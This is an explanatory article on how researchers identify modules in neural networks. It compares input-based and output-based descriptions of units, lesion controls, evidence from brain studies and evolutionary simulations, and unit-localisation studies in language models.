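# Identifying modules in neural networks by input features or by output labels

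## What a module is, and two ways of saying what it does

A module in a neural network is a group of its parts that does a distinct share of the network's work. The idea comes from engineering and biology, where a modular system is one that people can take apart, study piece by piece and put together in new ways. Most neural networks aren't designed to have modules. Training adjusts a very large number of values at once until the network produces the right outputs, and researchers have to find out afterwards whether the trained network divides into recognisable parts. This is difficult partly because they disagree about what counts as a module. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) compares modularity to beauty in art, as something everyone considers important but nobody has precisely defined.

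### Units, weights and logits

Much of the work on this question uses image classifiers, which take a picture and return a class label ("car", "cat") from a fixed list. A classifier consists of layers, and each layer consists of units. A unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function $f$. Its output is its activation:

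$$a = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

A common choice for $f$, the ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. Researchers say a unit "fires" on an image when the image gives it a high activation.

In a fully connected layer, every unit receives the activations of all the units in the previous layer. A convolutional layer slides a small set of weights across the image and computes a response at each position, so a pattern produces the same response wherever it appears. The resulting map of responses is called a channel, and researchers usually count it as a single unit because one set of weights produces the whole map.

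The last layer has one unit per class and outputs raw scores called logits, which a final step converts into probabilities that add up to one. The network's answer is the class with the highest logit. The last layer of a language model works in much the same way, except that the classes are tokens (words or pieces of words) and each logit scores one candidate for the next token. During training, a loss function measures how far the probabilities are from the right answer, and an algorithm adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, without assigning any unit a function.

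Interpretability researchers try to work out what computation a trained network performs, and modules would make this much easier. Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, points out that modern networks have as many as trillions of parameters and that one neuron can connect to more than 10,000 others, which rules out inspecting them one at a time. Programmers can manage large programs because they can read one function without holding the rest in mind. Researchers could study a network the same way if it had parts of that kind. Without such parts, understanding any component requires understanding a large fraction of the others. Filan's underlying concern is safety. A network can do well on its training data and then competently pursue the wrong goal in new circumstances, and someone who understood its parts might be able to predict this.

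### Wiring and function

Filan splits modularity into structural separation and functional specialisation. Much confusion in this area comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for the other.

A structural module is a group of units strongly connected to each other and weakly connected to the rest. Researchers look for modules by treating the network as a graph, with a node for each unit and a link for each weight, and searching for groups with few strong links between them. *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) defines modularity entirely by patterns of connectivity. This definition is attractive partly because researchers can apply it using only the weights, without running the network on any inputs.

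A functional module is a group identified by what it does, regardless of how it is wired. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) gives a version from neuroscience in which modularity comes in degrees. A system has some functional specialisation if a particular function consistently recruits only one sub-component, and it might count as modular if the specialisation is very pronounced.

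The two kinds of module probably coincide fairly often, but neither implies the other. For example, a network could be wired as two dense halves with a few links between them, and each half could learn to recognise every class. The halves would then duplicate each other's work instead of dividing it. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) makes the same point about networks that engineers build out of separate blocks, which may still represent the task in a redundant or entangled way. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) likewise concludes from work on toy networks that structural modularity does not in general guarantee functional specialisation.

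The inference also fails in the other direction, because different functions often depend on each other's results. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, give the example of working out what an object is and where it is. In a cluttered scene, knowing one helps with working out the other. A "what" module and a "where" module might therefore exchange so much information that a search for weakly linked groups would merge them.

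Functions can also share units. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) argues that units can be mere "wires" that transmit information, while the weights do the computing. Two functions could then use the same units but different weights, so the paper defines a functional module as a subset of weights. Features also share units in superposition, where a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) argues that a network without specialised units can still be modular in its computation.

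Functional modules are also much harder to test for. As Béna and Goodman explained in their 2021 paper, a group that is cut out and tested on its subtask alone will probably fail without retraining, because it has never trained on the subtask by itself and has always received input from outside. But retraining changes the function that the test was supposed to measure. All the practical methods work around this problem, and each makes its own assumptions.

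### A unit that fires on wheels

Suppose a unit in the middle of an image classifier fires whenever the picture contains a wheel. A researcher could describe the unit by its input, saying that it responds to round shapes of a certain kind, or by its effect, saying that it raises the logits for "car" and "bicycle". Both descriptions are correct, but she finds them in different ways. For the first, she shows the network many images and notes which ones make the unit fire. For the second, she turns the unit's activation up or down and observes how the logits change. Lange and colleagues call measures based on responses to inputs "upstream" and measures based on effects on the output or the loss "downstream".

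The choice matters because it decides which other units the wheel unit is grouped with. Grouping by input puts it with units that fire on plates, coins and clock faces. If we group by output instead, it joins units that fire on windscreens and handlebars. These objects look nothing like wheels, but the units that detect them also push the network towards "car" or "bicycle". Either group could reasonably be called a functional module, and the two might share hardly any units besides the wheel unit. We therefore can't say which module a unit belongs to until we specify the kind of similarity.

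Research on language models makes the same distinction, although there the word "feature" often means a component inside the model (a unit or a direction in its activity) rather than a property of the input. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a component that activates mainly on text about business and financial competition. Its inputs suggest the label "business", but amplifying it promotes the concept of war in the output. Both facts are needed to see that its role is to promote phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) sorts components into "input features", which mainly capture patterns in the text the model receives, and "output features", which mainly influence the tokens it generates.

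An output description also depends on which inputs are used to measure the component's effect. *From Input to Output* (2026) uses only contexts where the component fires. For the wheel unit, this would mean turning it up or down on street scenes. Forcing it to fire on a photograph of a cat might put the network into a state it almost never reaches by itself, and the logits could then change in ways that have little to do with the unit's usual effect.

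### Why a shared feature belongs to no single class

The wheel unit's activation raises both "car" and "bicycle", and with a longer list of labels it would presumably raise "bus" and "tractor" too. Its firing therefore narrows down the possible labels but doesn't determine which one is right.

How well a feature identifies a class also depends on the alternatives. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025) gives an example from handwritten digits. The bar across the top of a 7 is very useful for telling a 7 from a 1, but much less useful for telling a 7 from all nine other digits, because some of them also have a top bar.

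Sharing features also lets a network distinguish more classes with the same number of features. Ten yes-or-no features can pick out ten classes if each serves only one, but up to 1,024 if they are used in combination. This is some reason to expect the middle layers of a good classifier to contain many parts that serve several classes and few that serve only one. This has to change nearer the output, since the last layer has exactly one unit per class. A detector for a whole object can form before that layer. *Zoom In*, an essay that traces the connections between individual neurons in an image network, describes a car detector that the network builds from wheel and window detectors. Even then, the wheel detector remains available to other classes.

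Researchers need two notions of coherence for a group of units. A group is coherent with respect to an input feature if its members consistently respond to that feature, and with respect to a class label if its members consistently contribute to recognising the same class. A group of units that detect wheels of different sizes and at different angles would be coherent in the first sense. A group containing a wheel detector, a windscreen detector and a number-plate detector would have little coherence in the first sense but a good deal in the second. The distinction matters for real networks, since *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) found clusters of units that were coherent by input feature but not by class label.

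### Lesions and random groups

The standard way to find out what a group does is to switch it off, which researchers call a lesion or an ablation. Hod and colleagues set all the weights into and out of the group to zero and measure how much the network's accuracy on test images drops. This drop is the group's importance. If accuracy falls from 95% to 80%, the importance is 15 percentage points. Measuring the drop separately for each class gives evidence about coherence by label, because switching off a group that serves one class should reduce accuracy on that class much more than on the others.

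The argument for using importance and coherence together assumes an idealised modular network in which every subtask is necessary for good performance, only one group of units carries out each subtask, and each group carries out only one. If the first two conditions hold, removing a group must hurt performance, so modules should be important. If the third holds, the units in a group should respond to features relevant to the same subtask, so modules should be coherent. Real networks meet these conditions only roughly. For instance, if a network contains a backup copy of some function, lesioning either copy may not visibly reduce performance, and a working module will look unimportant.

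A single lesion can also mislead because one task may be more fragile than the other. If removing a group ruins task 1 and spares task 2, the group may be specialised for task 1, or task 1 may be so fragile that almost any damage would ruin it first. The usual remedy is to look for a double dissociation, in which lesioning group A impairs task 1 but not task 2 and lesioning group B does the reverse, since a difference in fragility cannot explain both results. Saha and colleagues describe this as neuroscience's gold standard for establishing modularity.

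Every claim of this sort also needs a comparison with random groups. If a researcher lesions a cluster of 40 units and accuracy drops by eight points, the drop means little until she knows how much accuracy drops when she lesions 40 units at random. The random groups should be the same size as the cluster and come from the same layer, because lesioning larger groups tends to do more damage and some layers are more sensitive to lesions than others. Coherence needs the same control, since lesioning any group will reduce accuracy on some class more than on the others.

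Hod and colleagues compare each cluster with 19 random groups. A cluster that is no different from a random group has a one in twenty chance of ranking first, so a single first place is weak evidence, but many first places across a network would be hard to explain by chance. Arad and colleagues use a similar control in language models. When they discard components that score badly on some measure, they also test the effect of discarding the same number at random.

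Matching for size and layer does not rule out every alternative explanation. If a cluster contains units with unusually large weights, lesioning it could greatly reduce performance even if the units have nothing to do with each other. Some methods need a different control. One trains a weight mask, a set of on/off switches that keeps only the weights needed for a chosen task. Béna and Goodman caution that training such a mask can uncover well-performing sub-networks even in a network with random weights, so the natural comparison is an untrained network.

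### Specialisation, reuse and compositional solutions

Finding a module doesn't show whether the network uses its modules sensibly. Csordás and colleagues distinguish two properties, specialisation and reuse, which they treat as matters of degree. Specialisation means that the network uses different modules for very different functions. Reuse means that it uses the same module each time it has to perform the same function.

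Arithmetic shows the difference between specialisation and reuse. A network that can add and multiply is specialised if it adds with one set of weights and multiplies with another. It reuses its multiplier if the same weights do the multiplication in both $a \times b$ and $(c + d) \times e$. Otherwise, it learns multiplication twice, in two places, and may still get every training example right.

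If modules are disjoint, later training can change one function without damaging the others. Reusing a module lets it learn from all the relevant examples, and what it learns in one place carries over to wherever else it is used. A network that instead has two separate multiplication modules may fail when the second receives numbers that only the first has trained on.

A compositional solution is made of parts that each do a subtask and can be reused and recombined. It is the main goal for anyone who wants networks to handle new combinations of familiar elements. Csordás and colleagues distinguish composition from reuse, because either can occur without the other. A network might compute $(c + d) \times e$ by feeding the output of an adder into a multiplier, but use a second adder for sums elsewhere, which is composition without reuse. There might also be reuse without composition, if addition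 and multiplication share the weights that read in the digits but the network never chains the two operations.

Reuse also complicates the search for modules that belong to a class. If "car" and "bicycle" share one wheel detector, no group of units can both contain everything needed to recognise cars and serve only cars. A researcher who looks for a self-contained "car" module will not find one, but she would also find none in a network without any modules, so she cannot tell the two cases apart from this result alone.

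## What brains and evolution suggest, and simulations that test it

Much of the reason for expecting modules in trained networks comes from neuroscience and biology. Neuroscientists have found brain areas that specialise in faces, movement or language, and biologists have long argued that evolution favours systems made of separable parts. But gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights during training, works very differently from evolution or brain development and might not produce anything similar. Some of these analogies are therefore only a reason to look for modules, while others include a specific proposed cause of modularity, which researchers can test in simulations.

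### Simon's watchmakers

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon gave the best-known general argument in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches each have 1,000 parts. Tempus assembles each watch in one go, and it falls apart whenever he puts it down to answer the telephone. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch, so a call undoes only the step he is working on. If there is a one per cent chance of a call each time a part is added, Hora completes a subassembly about nine times out of ten ($0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$), but Tempus completes a watch only about 43 times in a million attempts ($0.99^{1000}$). Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long per watch.

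Simon thought evolution worked under similar conditions, so complex organisms would mostly be ones that could form from stable simpler ones. He called such systems "nearly decomposable", meaning that interactions are strong within each subsystem and weak, but not negligible, between subsystems. Each subsystem behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run depends only on the aggregate behavior of the others. These subsystems nearly fit the definition of a structural module.

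Simon's argument doesn't transfer well to neural networks, because training doesn't assemble a network from parts. All the weights exist from the start and change together, and no progress is lost if training pauses. The argument is a reason to look for modules, but it gives us no way to predict what gradient descent will find.

### Specialised areas in the brain

In the 1970s the neuroscientist Semir Zeki recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys. In one area, V5 (also called MT), most cells responded to movement in a particular direction, whatever the object's colour. In another, V4, many cells responded to particular colours. Brain scans later showed a similar division in people.

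Leslie Ungerleider and Mortimer Mishkin proposed a larger division in 1982. One pathway runs from the visual cortex down into the temporal lobe and identifies objects, and another runs up into the parietal lobe and locates them. Melvyn Goodale and David Milner revised this in 1992, arguing that the upper pathway guides action and is closer to "how" than "where". A patient called D.F., who had lost most of her ability to recognise shapes after carbon monoxide poisoning, couldn't say which way a slot was tilted, but she turned a card to the correct angle when she posted it through. Ungerleider and Mishkin had distinguished the pathways by the visual information each one processes, whereas Goodale and Milner put more weight on how each one's output is used. The choice between input and output descriptions arises for a large part of the brain as well as for a single wheel detector.

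The most famous specialised brain area is probably the fusiform face area. Nancy Kanwisher, Josh McDermott and Marvin Chun reported in 1997 that a patch on the underside of the brain responded more to faces than to common objects in 12 of the 15 people they scanned. They then compared its response to faces with its response to scrambled faces, houses and hands, to check that it wasn't responding to a simpler property of the pictures.

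Specialisation of this kind might be essential to intelligence, or it might be an accident of how our brains evolved. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) use variation between people to narrow this down. Language usually sits in the left hemisphere, but in some people it sits in the right with no apparent loss of ability. People who lose a whole hemisphere early in life can develop close to normal abilities. So neither left-sided language nor having two hemispheres can be essential to intelligence. Specialisation is a better candidate, because virtually every healthy brain has the same broad set of specialised networks. This evidence is suggestive at most, since people also inherit much the same programme of brain development, which could also explain why they share these networks.

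### What neurologists infer from damage

Scans and recordings show which stimuli activate a brain area, so they are upstream measures. Béna and Goodman cite a comparison by the neuroscientists Ralph Adolphs and David Anderson, that you learn little about what makes a car move by reading its speedometer. Evidence about what an area contributes comes mostly from brain damage.

Neurologists can't choose where brain damage occurs, so they look for patients with opposite deficits, a pattern called a double dissociation. A woman known as L.M. lost the ability to see movement after a blood clot damaged both sides of her brain. Tea flowing from a pot looked frozen to her, though she could still see colours and recognise objects. Other patients lose colour vision after damage near V4 but still see things move.

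Lesion evidence does not show that each ability has its own module. David Plaut (1995) trained a network to get from the spelling of a word to its meaning. Lesions in one part impaired its performance more on abstract words, and severe lesions in another part impaired it more on concrete words, although neither part was dedicated to either kind of word. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording made a similar point in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They simulated the processor of an early games console and disabled its transistors one at a time. Disabling some transistors stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong, from starting. The chip has no module for Donkey Kong, and these transistors presumably do some low-level job that the other games happened not to need. Béna and Goodman warn that double dissociations based on single lesions can mislead for reasons like this.

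Researchers can at least lesion many groups of units in many copies of an artificial network, and they can look for double dissociations between directions of activity as well as between groups of units. Neither option removes Plaut's problem, because a double dissociation shows only that two parts contribute differently to two tasks, not that each part does one task.

### Fodor's stricter modules

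In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor used the word "module" for something much narrower than a brain area that responds more to some inputs than to others. His central requirement, which he called informational encapsulation, was that a module has very limited access to information elsewhere in the mind. Visual illusions are the standard example. If two lines of equal length have arrowheads pointing in opposite directions, one looks longer even to someone who has just measured both, because the visual system can't use what the person knows. Fodor thought that perception and language had such modules and that general reasoning did not.

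Béna and Goodman take four testable properties of modules from Fodor and later authors. A module carries out a sub-function of some larger function, it operates only on specific kinds of input, damage to it leaves other modules working, and it has restricted access to outside information. Most studies of artificial networks test the second or third property. Very few test the fourth, and a group of units in an ordinary layer would probably lack it, since each unit receives the activations of the whole previous layer.

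Evolutionary psychologists use a looser notion of a module than Fodor's. *Allocating structure to function* quotes Clark Barrett and Robert Kurzban, who treat modules as functionally specialised mechanisms that accept only certain inputs. For example, a system that judges how many things are present accepts only scenes that another mechanism has already divided into objects. The face area could be a module in this sense without being one in Fodor's. The brain evidence supports looking for specialisation in trained networks much more than it supports looking for encapsulation.

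### Cells and areas that do several things

Some evidence from brains points the other way. Mattia Rigotti and colleagues (2013) analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys doing memory tasks. Many cells responded to combinations, such as a particular picture in a particular position in a sequence, and these responses weren't the sum of a response to the picture and a response to the position. This is called mixed selectivity. A cell that only adds up its inputs can't detect "exactly one of A and B" from one cell that signals A and another that signals B, but it can if a third cell signals A and B together. A brain made entirely of single-purpose cells would therefore make some distinctions harder to read out.

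Information can also spread across an area that looks specialised. James Haxby and colleagues (2001) scanned people looking at faces, houses, cats, chairs and other categories. The researchers could tell which category a person was looking at from the pattern of activity across the temporal lobe, even after excluding the places that responded most strongly to that category. So an area can represent more than the category it responds to most strongly. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* describes a central debate, still unresolved, over whether the visual cortex has specialised mechanisms for categories like faces or processes all objects in the same way.

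Language is the clearest case of a division that theory predicts but researchers have not found. Linguists distinguish syntax (how words combine) from semantics (what they mean), and according to several theories, syntax has its own brain region. Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues (2020) looked for such a region with three kinds of experiment. In one, they compared responses to sentences with grammatical errors and sentences with words that made no sense. No part of the language network responded more strongly to syntax than to word meaning, and neither did smaller sets of voxels, the cubes of tissue that a scanner measures. A voxel contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, so a finer division could still exist. But researchers who expect modules to match the functions listed in textbooks may be looking for the wrong ones.

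### Goals that change but share subgoals

Even if modularity helps organisms adapt, this alone doesn't explain why it evolved, because selection favours whatever works now and the benefit comes later, when the environment changes. Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed a solution they called modularly varying goals in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005).

They evolved small logic circuits in a computer. Each circuit had four inputs, X, Y, Z and W, and its first goal was to answer "true" when exactly one of X and Y was true *and* exactly one of Z and W was true. The algorithm scored every circuit in the population by how many input combinations it got right, copied the better ones with random changes, and repeated. Every 20 generations it switched to a second goal, which was the same except that "and" became "or". Both goals require the same two sub-results and differ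 only in the last step, so a circuit that computes the sub-results in separate places can meet the new goal with a small change near its output. In a circuit that mixes the two computations, a change that fixes one thing tends to break another. Over many switches, descendants of the separated circuits recover sooner and spread through the population.

Populations evolved modular circuits when their goals switched, but when the goal stayed constant, their circuits worked without having clear modules. The same happened with small neural networks that had to recognise patterns on an artificial retina. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) add in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* that evolution can be much faster with changing goals than with a constant one.

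This mechanism has been tested in simulation, but its importance in nature is less clear. Bacteria whose environments change more often have more modular metabolic networks, which fits the theory, though this correlation across species could have other explanations. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, object that nobody knows how many natural environments change in this modular way, or whether they change fast enough. The theory also has trouble explaining modularity in traits whose demands hardly vary. For example, the genes that divide an insect's body into segments form a robust module, even though an insect always needs segments.

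An ordinary image classifier trains towards one fixed goal, so if Kashtan and Alon's result carried over directly, we would expect the classifier not to develop clear modules.

### A cost on connections

Clune and colleagues tested a possible cause of modularity that doesn't require a changing environment. Connections in a nervous system take material to build and energy to run, and longer ones cause delays. If selection favours fewer and shorter connections, networks should lose the ones they don't need, and modularity could arise as a by-product.

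Their main task came from Kashtan and Alon. A network receives eight pixels as input, four on the left and four on the right, and certain patterns on each side count as an "object". The task is to detect whether both sides contain an object. Only 256 pictures are possible, so the researchers could test every network on all of them. Selection depended on accuracy alone in one condition, and on both accuracy and the total squared length of the connections in the other. The length objective counted only 25% of the time, so that accuracy mattered more. Each condition had 50 trials of 25,000 generations, and the goal never changed.

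They measured structural modularity with the score Q, which compares the links inside groups with the number expected by chance. Béna and Goodman write it as

$$Q = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{ij}\left(A_{ij} - P_{ij}\right)\delta_{g_i g_j}$$

where $M$ is the number of links, $A_{ij}$ is 1 if there is a link between units $i$ and $j$, $P_{ij}$ is the probability of that link after random rewiring, and $\delta_{g_i g_j}$ is 1 if the two units are in the same group and 0 otherwise. A network with no more links inside its groups than chance would produce scores 0. With two groups of equal size the maximum is 0.5.

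| Result | Accuracy only | Accuracy and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity score Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Trials with left and right inputs in separate groups | 0% | 56% |
| Trials with one unit that solves the left side and one that solves the right | 0% | 39% |
| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt when "both sides" becomes "either side" | 3 with cost, 65 without | (same comparison) |
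| Generations to adapt in the opposite direction | 12 with cost, 222.5 without | (same comparison) |

The connection cost improved accuracy as well as modularity, even though it was an extra constraint. To find out why, Clune and colleagues searched for the most accurate network at every combination of cost and modularity. They found perfect networks at almost every combination, including high cost and low modularity, so selection for accuracy alone does not favour modules. However, the lowest-cost perfect networks were all modular. The cost pushed populations towards these networks, which also had fewer connections to get right.

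Networks that evolved with a connection cost adapted faster even though nothing in the experiment rewarded adaptability. When the researchers changed the question from "both sides" to "either side", these networks typically needed three generations to adjust, compared with 65 for networks that evolved without the cost. In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) found that a connection cost also produces modules within modules on tasks with that structure, and that networks without the cost don't become hierarchical even on those tasks.

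Clune and colleagues also ran a control experiment with a task that doesn't divide into parts, in which the network has to detect whether any four pixels are on. A connection cost raised Q there too, though to a lower level than on the divisible task. Networks evolved with a connection cost tend to be clustered whatever they compute, so a high Q by itself is poor evidence that a network has divided up its task. The separation of left and right is better evidence, and it failed to appear in 44% of the trials with a connection cost.

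A connection cost is also a tested mechanism for modularity, and it has better biological support than changing goals because several studies suggest that brains keep their total wiring short. It is less certain whether it works in networks trained by gradient descent. Béna and Goodman cite two later studies, from 2022 and 2023, in which a connection cost alone did not lead to clear modularity and the researchers had to add something else.

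### How separate the wiring has to be

Even if some pressure does produce separate wiring, the parts may not do different jobs. Béna and Goodman measured how much separation it takes for them to specialize. They built the modules by hand so that they could set the separation exactly.

Their network has two modules of 25 units, and each module sees its own handwritten digit. The network must pick out one of the two digits, and which one depends on whether their sum is odd or even. An efficient solution is for each module to recognise its own digit and to send the other a single bit, "odd" or "even". The researchers varied $p$, the fraction of possible links between the modules that actually exist. For this design the modularity score works out as

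$$Q = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}$$

which runs from 0, when every link exists, towards 0.5 as the links disappear.

They measured specialisation in three ways: training a small additional network to read each digit from one module's activity, switching off a module and recording which digit became harder to identify, and checking whether a module's activity stayed similar when only one digit changed. From each measure they computed how much more strongly a module relates to the first digit than to the second. A network scores 1 if each module specialises completely in a different digit and 0 if the modules don't differ.

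All three measures agreed. Specialisation was weak even when Q was above 0.4, and it rose sharply only close to the maximum. The formula makes this less surprising. A Q of 0.4 corresponds to $p = 1/9$, which still leaves about 70 links in each direction to carry a message of one bit. With that much capacity, each module can learn a good deal about the other's digit. (The score of 0.42 in Clune and colleagues' experiment isn't directly comparable, because their method searches for the best division into any number of groups.)

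Specialisation also depended heavily on two other conditions. The digits had to vary independently, because specialising helps less when one digit can be predicted from the other. Resources also had to be scarce. When both modules received both digits, they specialised only once each was too small to recognise two digits by itself. Large modern networks have plenty of units, which is some reason to doubt that lack of space would make them specialise, although they also have far more to learn than two digits.

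Specialisation also changed over time. It dropped as soon as well-connected modules began to communicate. When only one digit was visible, the module assigned to the other digit began to specialise in the visible one. A lesion at one moment could therefore suggest a different division of labour from a lesion a few steps later.

These are toy networks, and their modules were designed rather than learned in training. We can't infer from them how often separate wiring and separate functions occur together in larger networks.

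### Noise that grows with activity

Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, build on another property of neurons, that a neuron's firing rate varies more when it fires faster. In some cases the variance is proportional to the average rate, as in a Poisson distribution. The researchers added similar noise to a network's units, with variance proportional to $|h|^\alpha$ for a unit with activation $h$. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the same noise at every level of activity, $\alpha = 1$ gives Poisson-like noise, and $\alpha = 2$ gives noise whose typical size is proportional to the activation.

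The test task has four inputs and four outputs, and each output is a curved function of just one input. A modular network would keep four separate channels, but there are many more ways for a network to mix the inputs in its early layers and unmix them later. Training produced mixed solutions without noise or with $\alpha = 0$, and four separate channels with $\alpha = 1$ or $\alpha = 2$.

The reason becomes clearer from the error that the noise causes. In a network with one hidden layer, a hidden unit $j$ with noise $\eta_j$ passes an error of $w_{kj}\eta_j$ to output $k$, where $w_{kj}$ is the weight between them. Squaring these errors, averaging over the noise and adding them up gives the expected extra loss:

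$$\Delta L = \sigma^2 \sum_{k,j} w_{kj}^2\,|h_j|^\alpha$$

where $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. When $\alpha = 0$ the activations drop out and only the squared weights remain. This is the penalty that engineers know as weight decay, and it doesn't discourage mixing, because a network can blend its channels without changing the sum of the squared weights. When $\alpha$ is above zero, the loss also depends on how active each unit is. A mixed network relies on signals from irrelevant inputs cancelling each other out, and noisy signals don't cancel exactly.

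Qian and colleagues then removed the noise and added the formula to the loss directly, summed over all the layers. This penalty multiplies each unit's squared outgoing weights by its activity, usually with $\alpha = 2$. It produced the same four channels, while weight decay did not. A penalty on activity alone also produced modules, but it left some units permanently silent. The product avoids this because a unit with very small outgoing weights is barely penalized for being active, so it can come back into use. Units whose output levels off for large inputs gave weaker modules than ReLUs, and a purely linear network trained with the $\alpha = 2$ noise gave none. Dropout, which switches units off at random during training, also encouraged modules, since the disturbance it causes grows with a unit's activity.

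In a harder version of the task, the network had to blend two of the inputs before applying the functions. It blended them in its first layer and kept four separate channels in the later layers. When the task required blending at the end instead, the network did it in the last layer. The penalty therefore cut connections but left the mixing that the task required.

The main limitation is the amount of data required. To learn that an output doesn't depend on an input, the network needs training examples close enough together to reveal it, and the number required grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If ten examples were enough for one input, the scaling argument would require about 40,000 for four inputs and 800 million for eight. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty doesn't remove this problem, but they found that networks trained with enough data to become modular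 coped better with noise at test time.

Noise-driven modularity is a tested mechanism for small networks on tasks that divide into parts. These experiments don't show that noisy firing made brains modular, so the connection to brains is only an inspiration so far. Other researchers have tried penalties that make a network's weights easier to cluster, without this kind of biological rationale.

### Faces and objects in one network

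All of these simulations add a pressure that ordinary training lacks. Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, tested whether specialisation would appear without one. They trained image networks to recognise individual faces, kinds of object, or both. Networks trained on only one task did badly on the other. In the network trained on both, they ranked units by how much each task depended on them and lesioned the most important ones. Lesioning the top units for one task mainly hurt performance on that task. Other visual categories separated to varying degrees.

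This tests the hypothesis that a separate face system in the brain is a good solution to recognising both faces and objects. The result shows that optimising a network for both tasks can be enough to produce separate systems, without a connection cost or a built-in face module. As Dobs and colleagues recognise, it is still a conjecture that brains specialise for the same reason. The two tasks are also easy to separate, because they share no labels and because telling one person from another requires fine distinctions among very similar images, while telling a chair from a dog doesn't. From Béna and Goodman's results, we would expect more specialisation here than among the classes of an ordinary classifier.

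The argument depends on the lesions, because units can prefer faces without any learning. Song, Baek and colleagues (2020, abstract for the *29th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting*) randomly shuffled the weights of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and then showed it pictures of faces and of 15 other classes. Some units still responded selectively to faces. If Dobs and colleagues had only reported face-selective units, an untrained network could have matched the finding.

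### Brain localisers in language models

Neuroscientists find the language network in each person's brain with a localiser. They scan the person reading sentences and then lists of made-up words, and mark the places that respond more to the sentences. The same method is an obvious one to try on language models, partly because their internal activity predicts activity in the human language network. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) describes this similarity but doesn't claim a one-to-one correspondence.

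AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, ran the localiser on 18 language models and switched off the units that best distinguished sentences from non-words. EPFL, the Swiss university where most of the team worked, puts these units at about 1% of the total. Without them, the models could no longer write coherent text or do well on language tests, whereas switching off the same number of random units had no such effect.

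So the selected units matter, but it is harder to say that they matter only for language. A model that can't produce coherent text will fail at almost any task that uses text, including arithmetic and reasoning about people. Showing specialisation would also require finding units whose removal damages reasoning but leaves language intact. AlKhamissi and colleagues tried localisers for reasoning and for social understanding, and the results differed a lot from model to model.

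A follow-up by some of the same researchers had more discouraging results. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) used localisers for mathematics and for theory of mind (reasoning about what other people think) on 11 language models and five models that also process images. As a stricter control, they also removed the units that were least active during the task. They found that this sometimes did more damage than removing the most active ones. Removing units found by the mathematics localiser also often impaired theory of mind more than removing units found by the theory-of-mind localiser.

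This is what we might expect from a method that chooses units by their input. A localiser finds units that respond differently to two kinds of text, and the model's answer may or may not depend on them. Han and colleagues used a method that includes both sides. They wrote pairs of almost identical problems with different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", and gave each unit the score

$$\text{score}_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right)\times\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i}$$

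where $z_i$ is the unit's activation on each version and $\mathcal{L}$ is the difference between the logits of the two answers. The first factor is large if the unit responds to the change in the problem, and the second is large if the answer is sensitive to the unit. A unit needs both for a high score.

They did this for 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning (mathematics, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning, with six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. They took the top 0.1% of units for each task. Two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of these units on average, and two tasks from different domains shared 3.0%. They then replaced the activations of one task's top units with the same units' activations on the alternative problem and tested the model on the other tasks.

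| Domain of the lesioned units | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the same domain | Accuracy lost on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

This is much stronger evidence than a single localiser provides, because it includes double dissociations between all four domains. The models also kept most of their reasoning ability when the language units were disrupted, perhaps because these lesions were smaller and gentler than switching units off. At a finer scale, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) report in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* that different kinds of grammatical agreement share units.

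Tasks within a domain might share units only because they share vocabulary. Han and colleagues checked this with GPT-2, a much older and weaker model that can represent word meanings but can't solve the reasoning tasks. It separated language from everything else, but not the three kinds of reasoning from each other. Even in the capable models, an overlap of 12.9% means that two tasks in the same domain have mostly different top units, so the domains look more like loose groups of related tasks than single modules.

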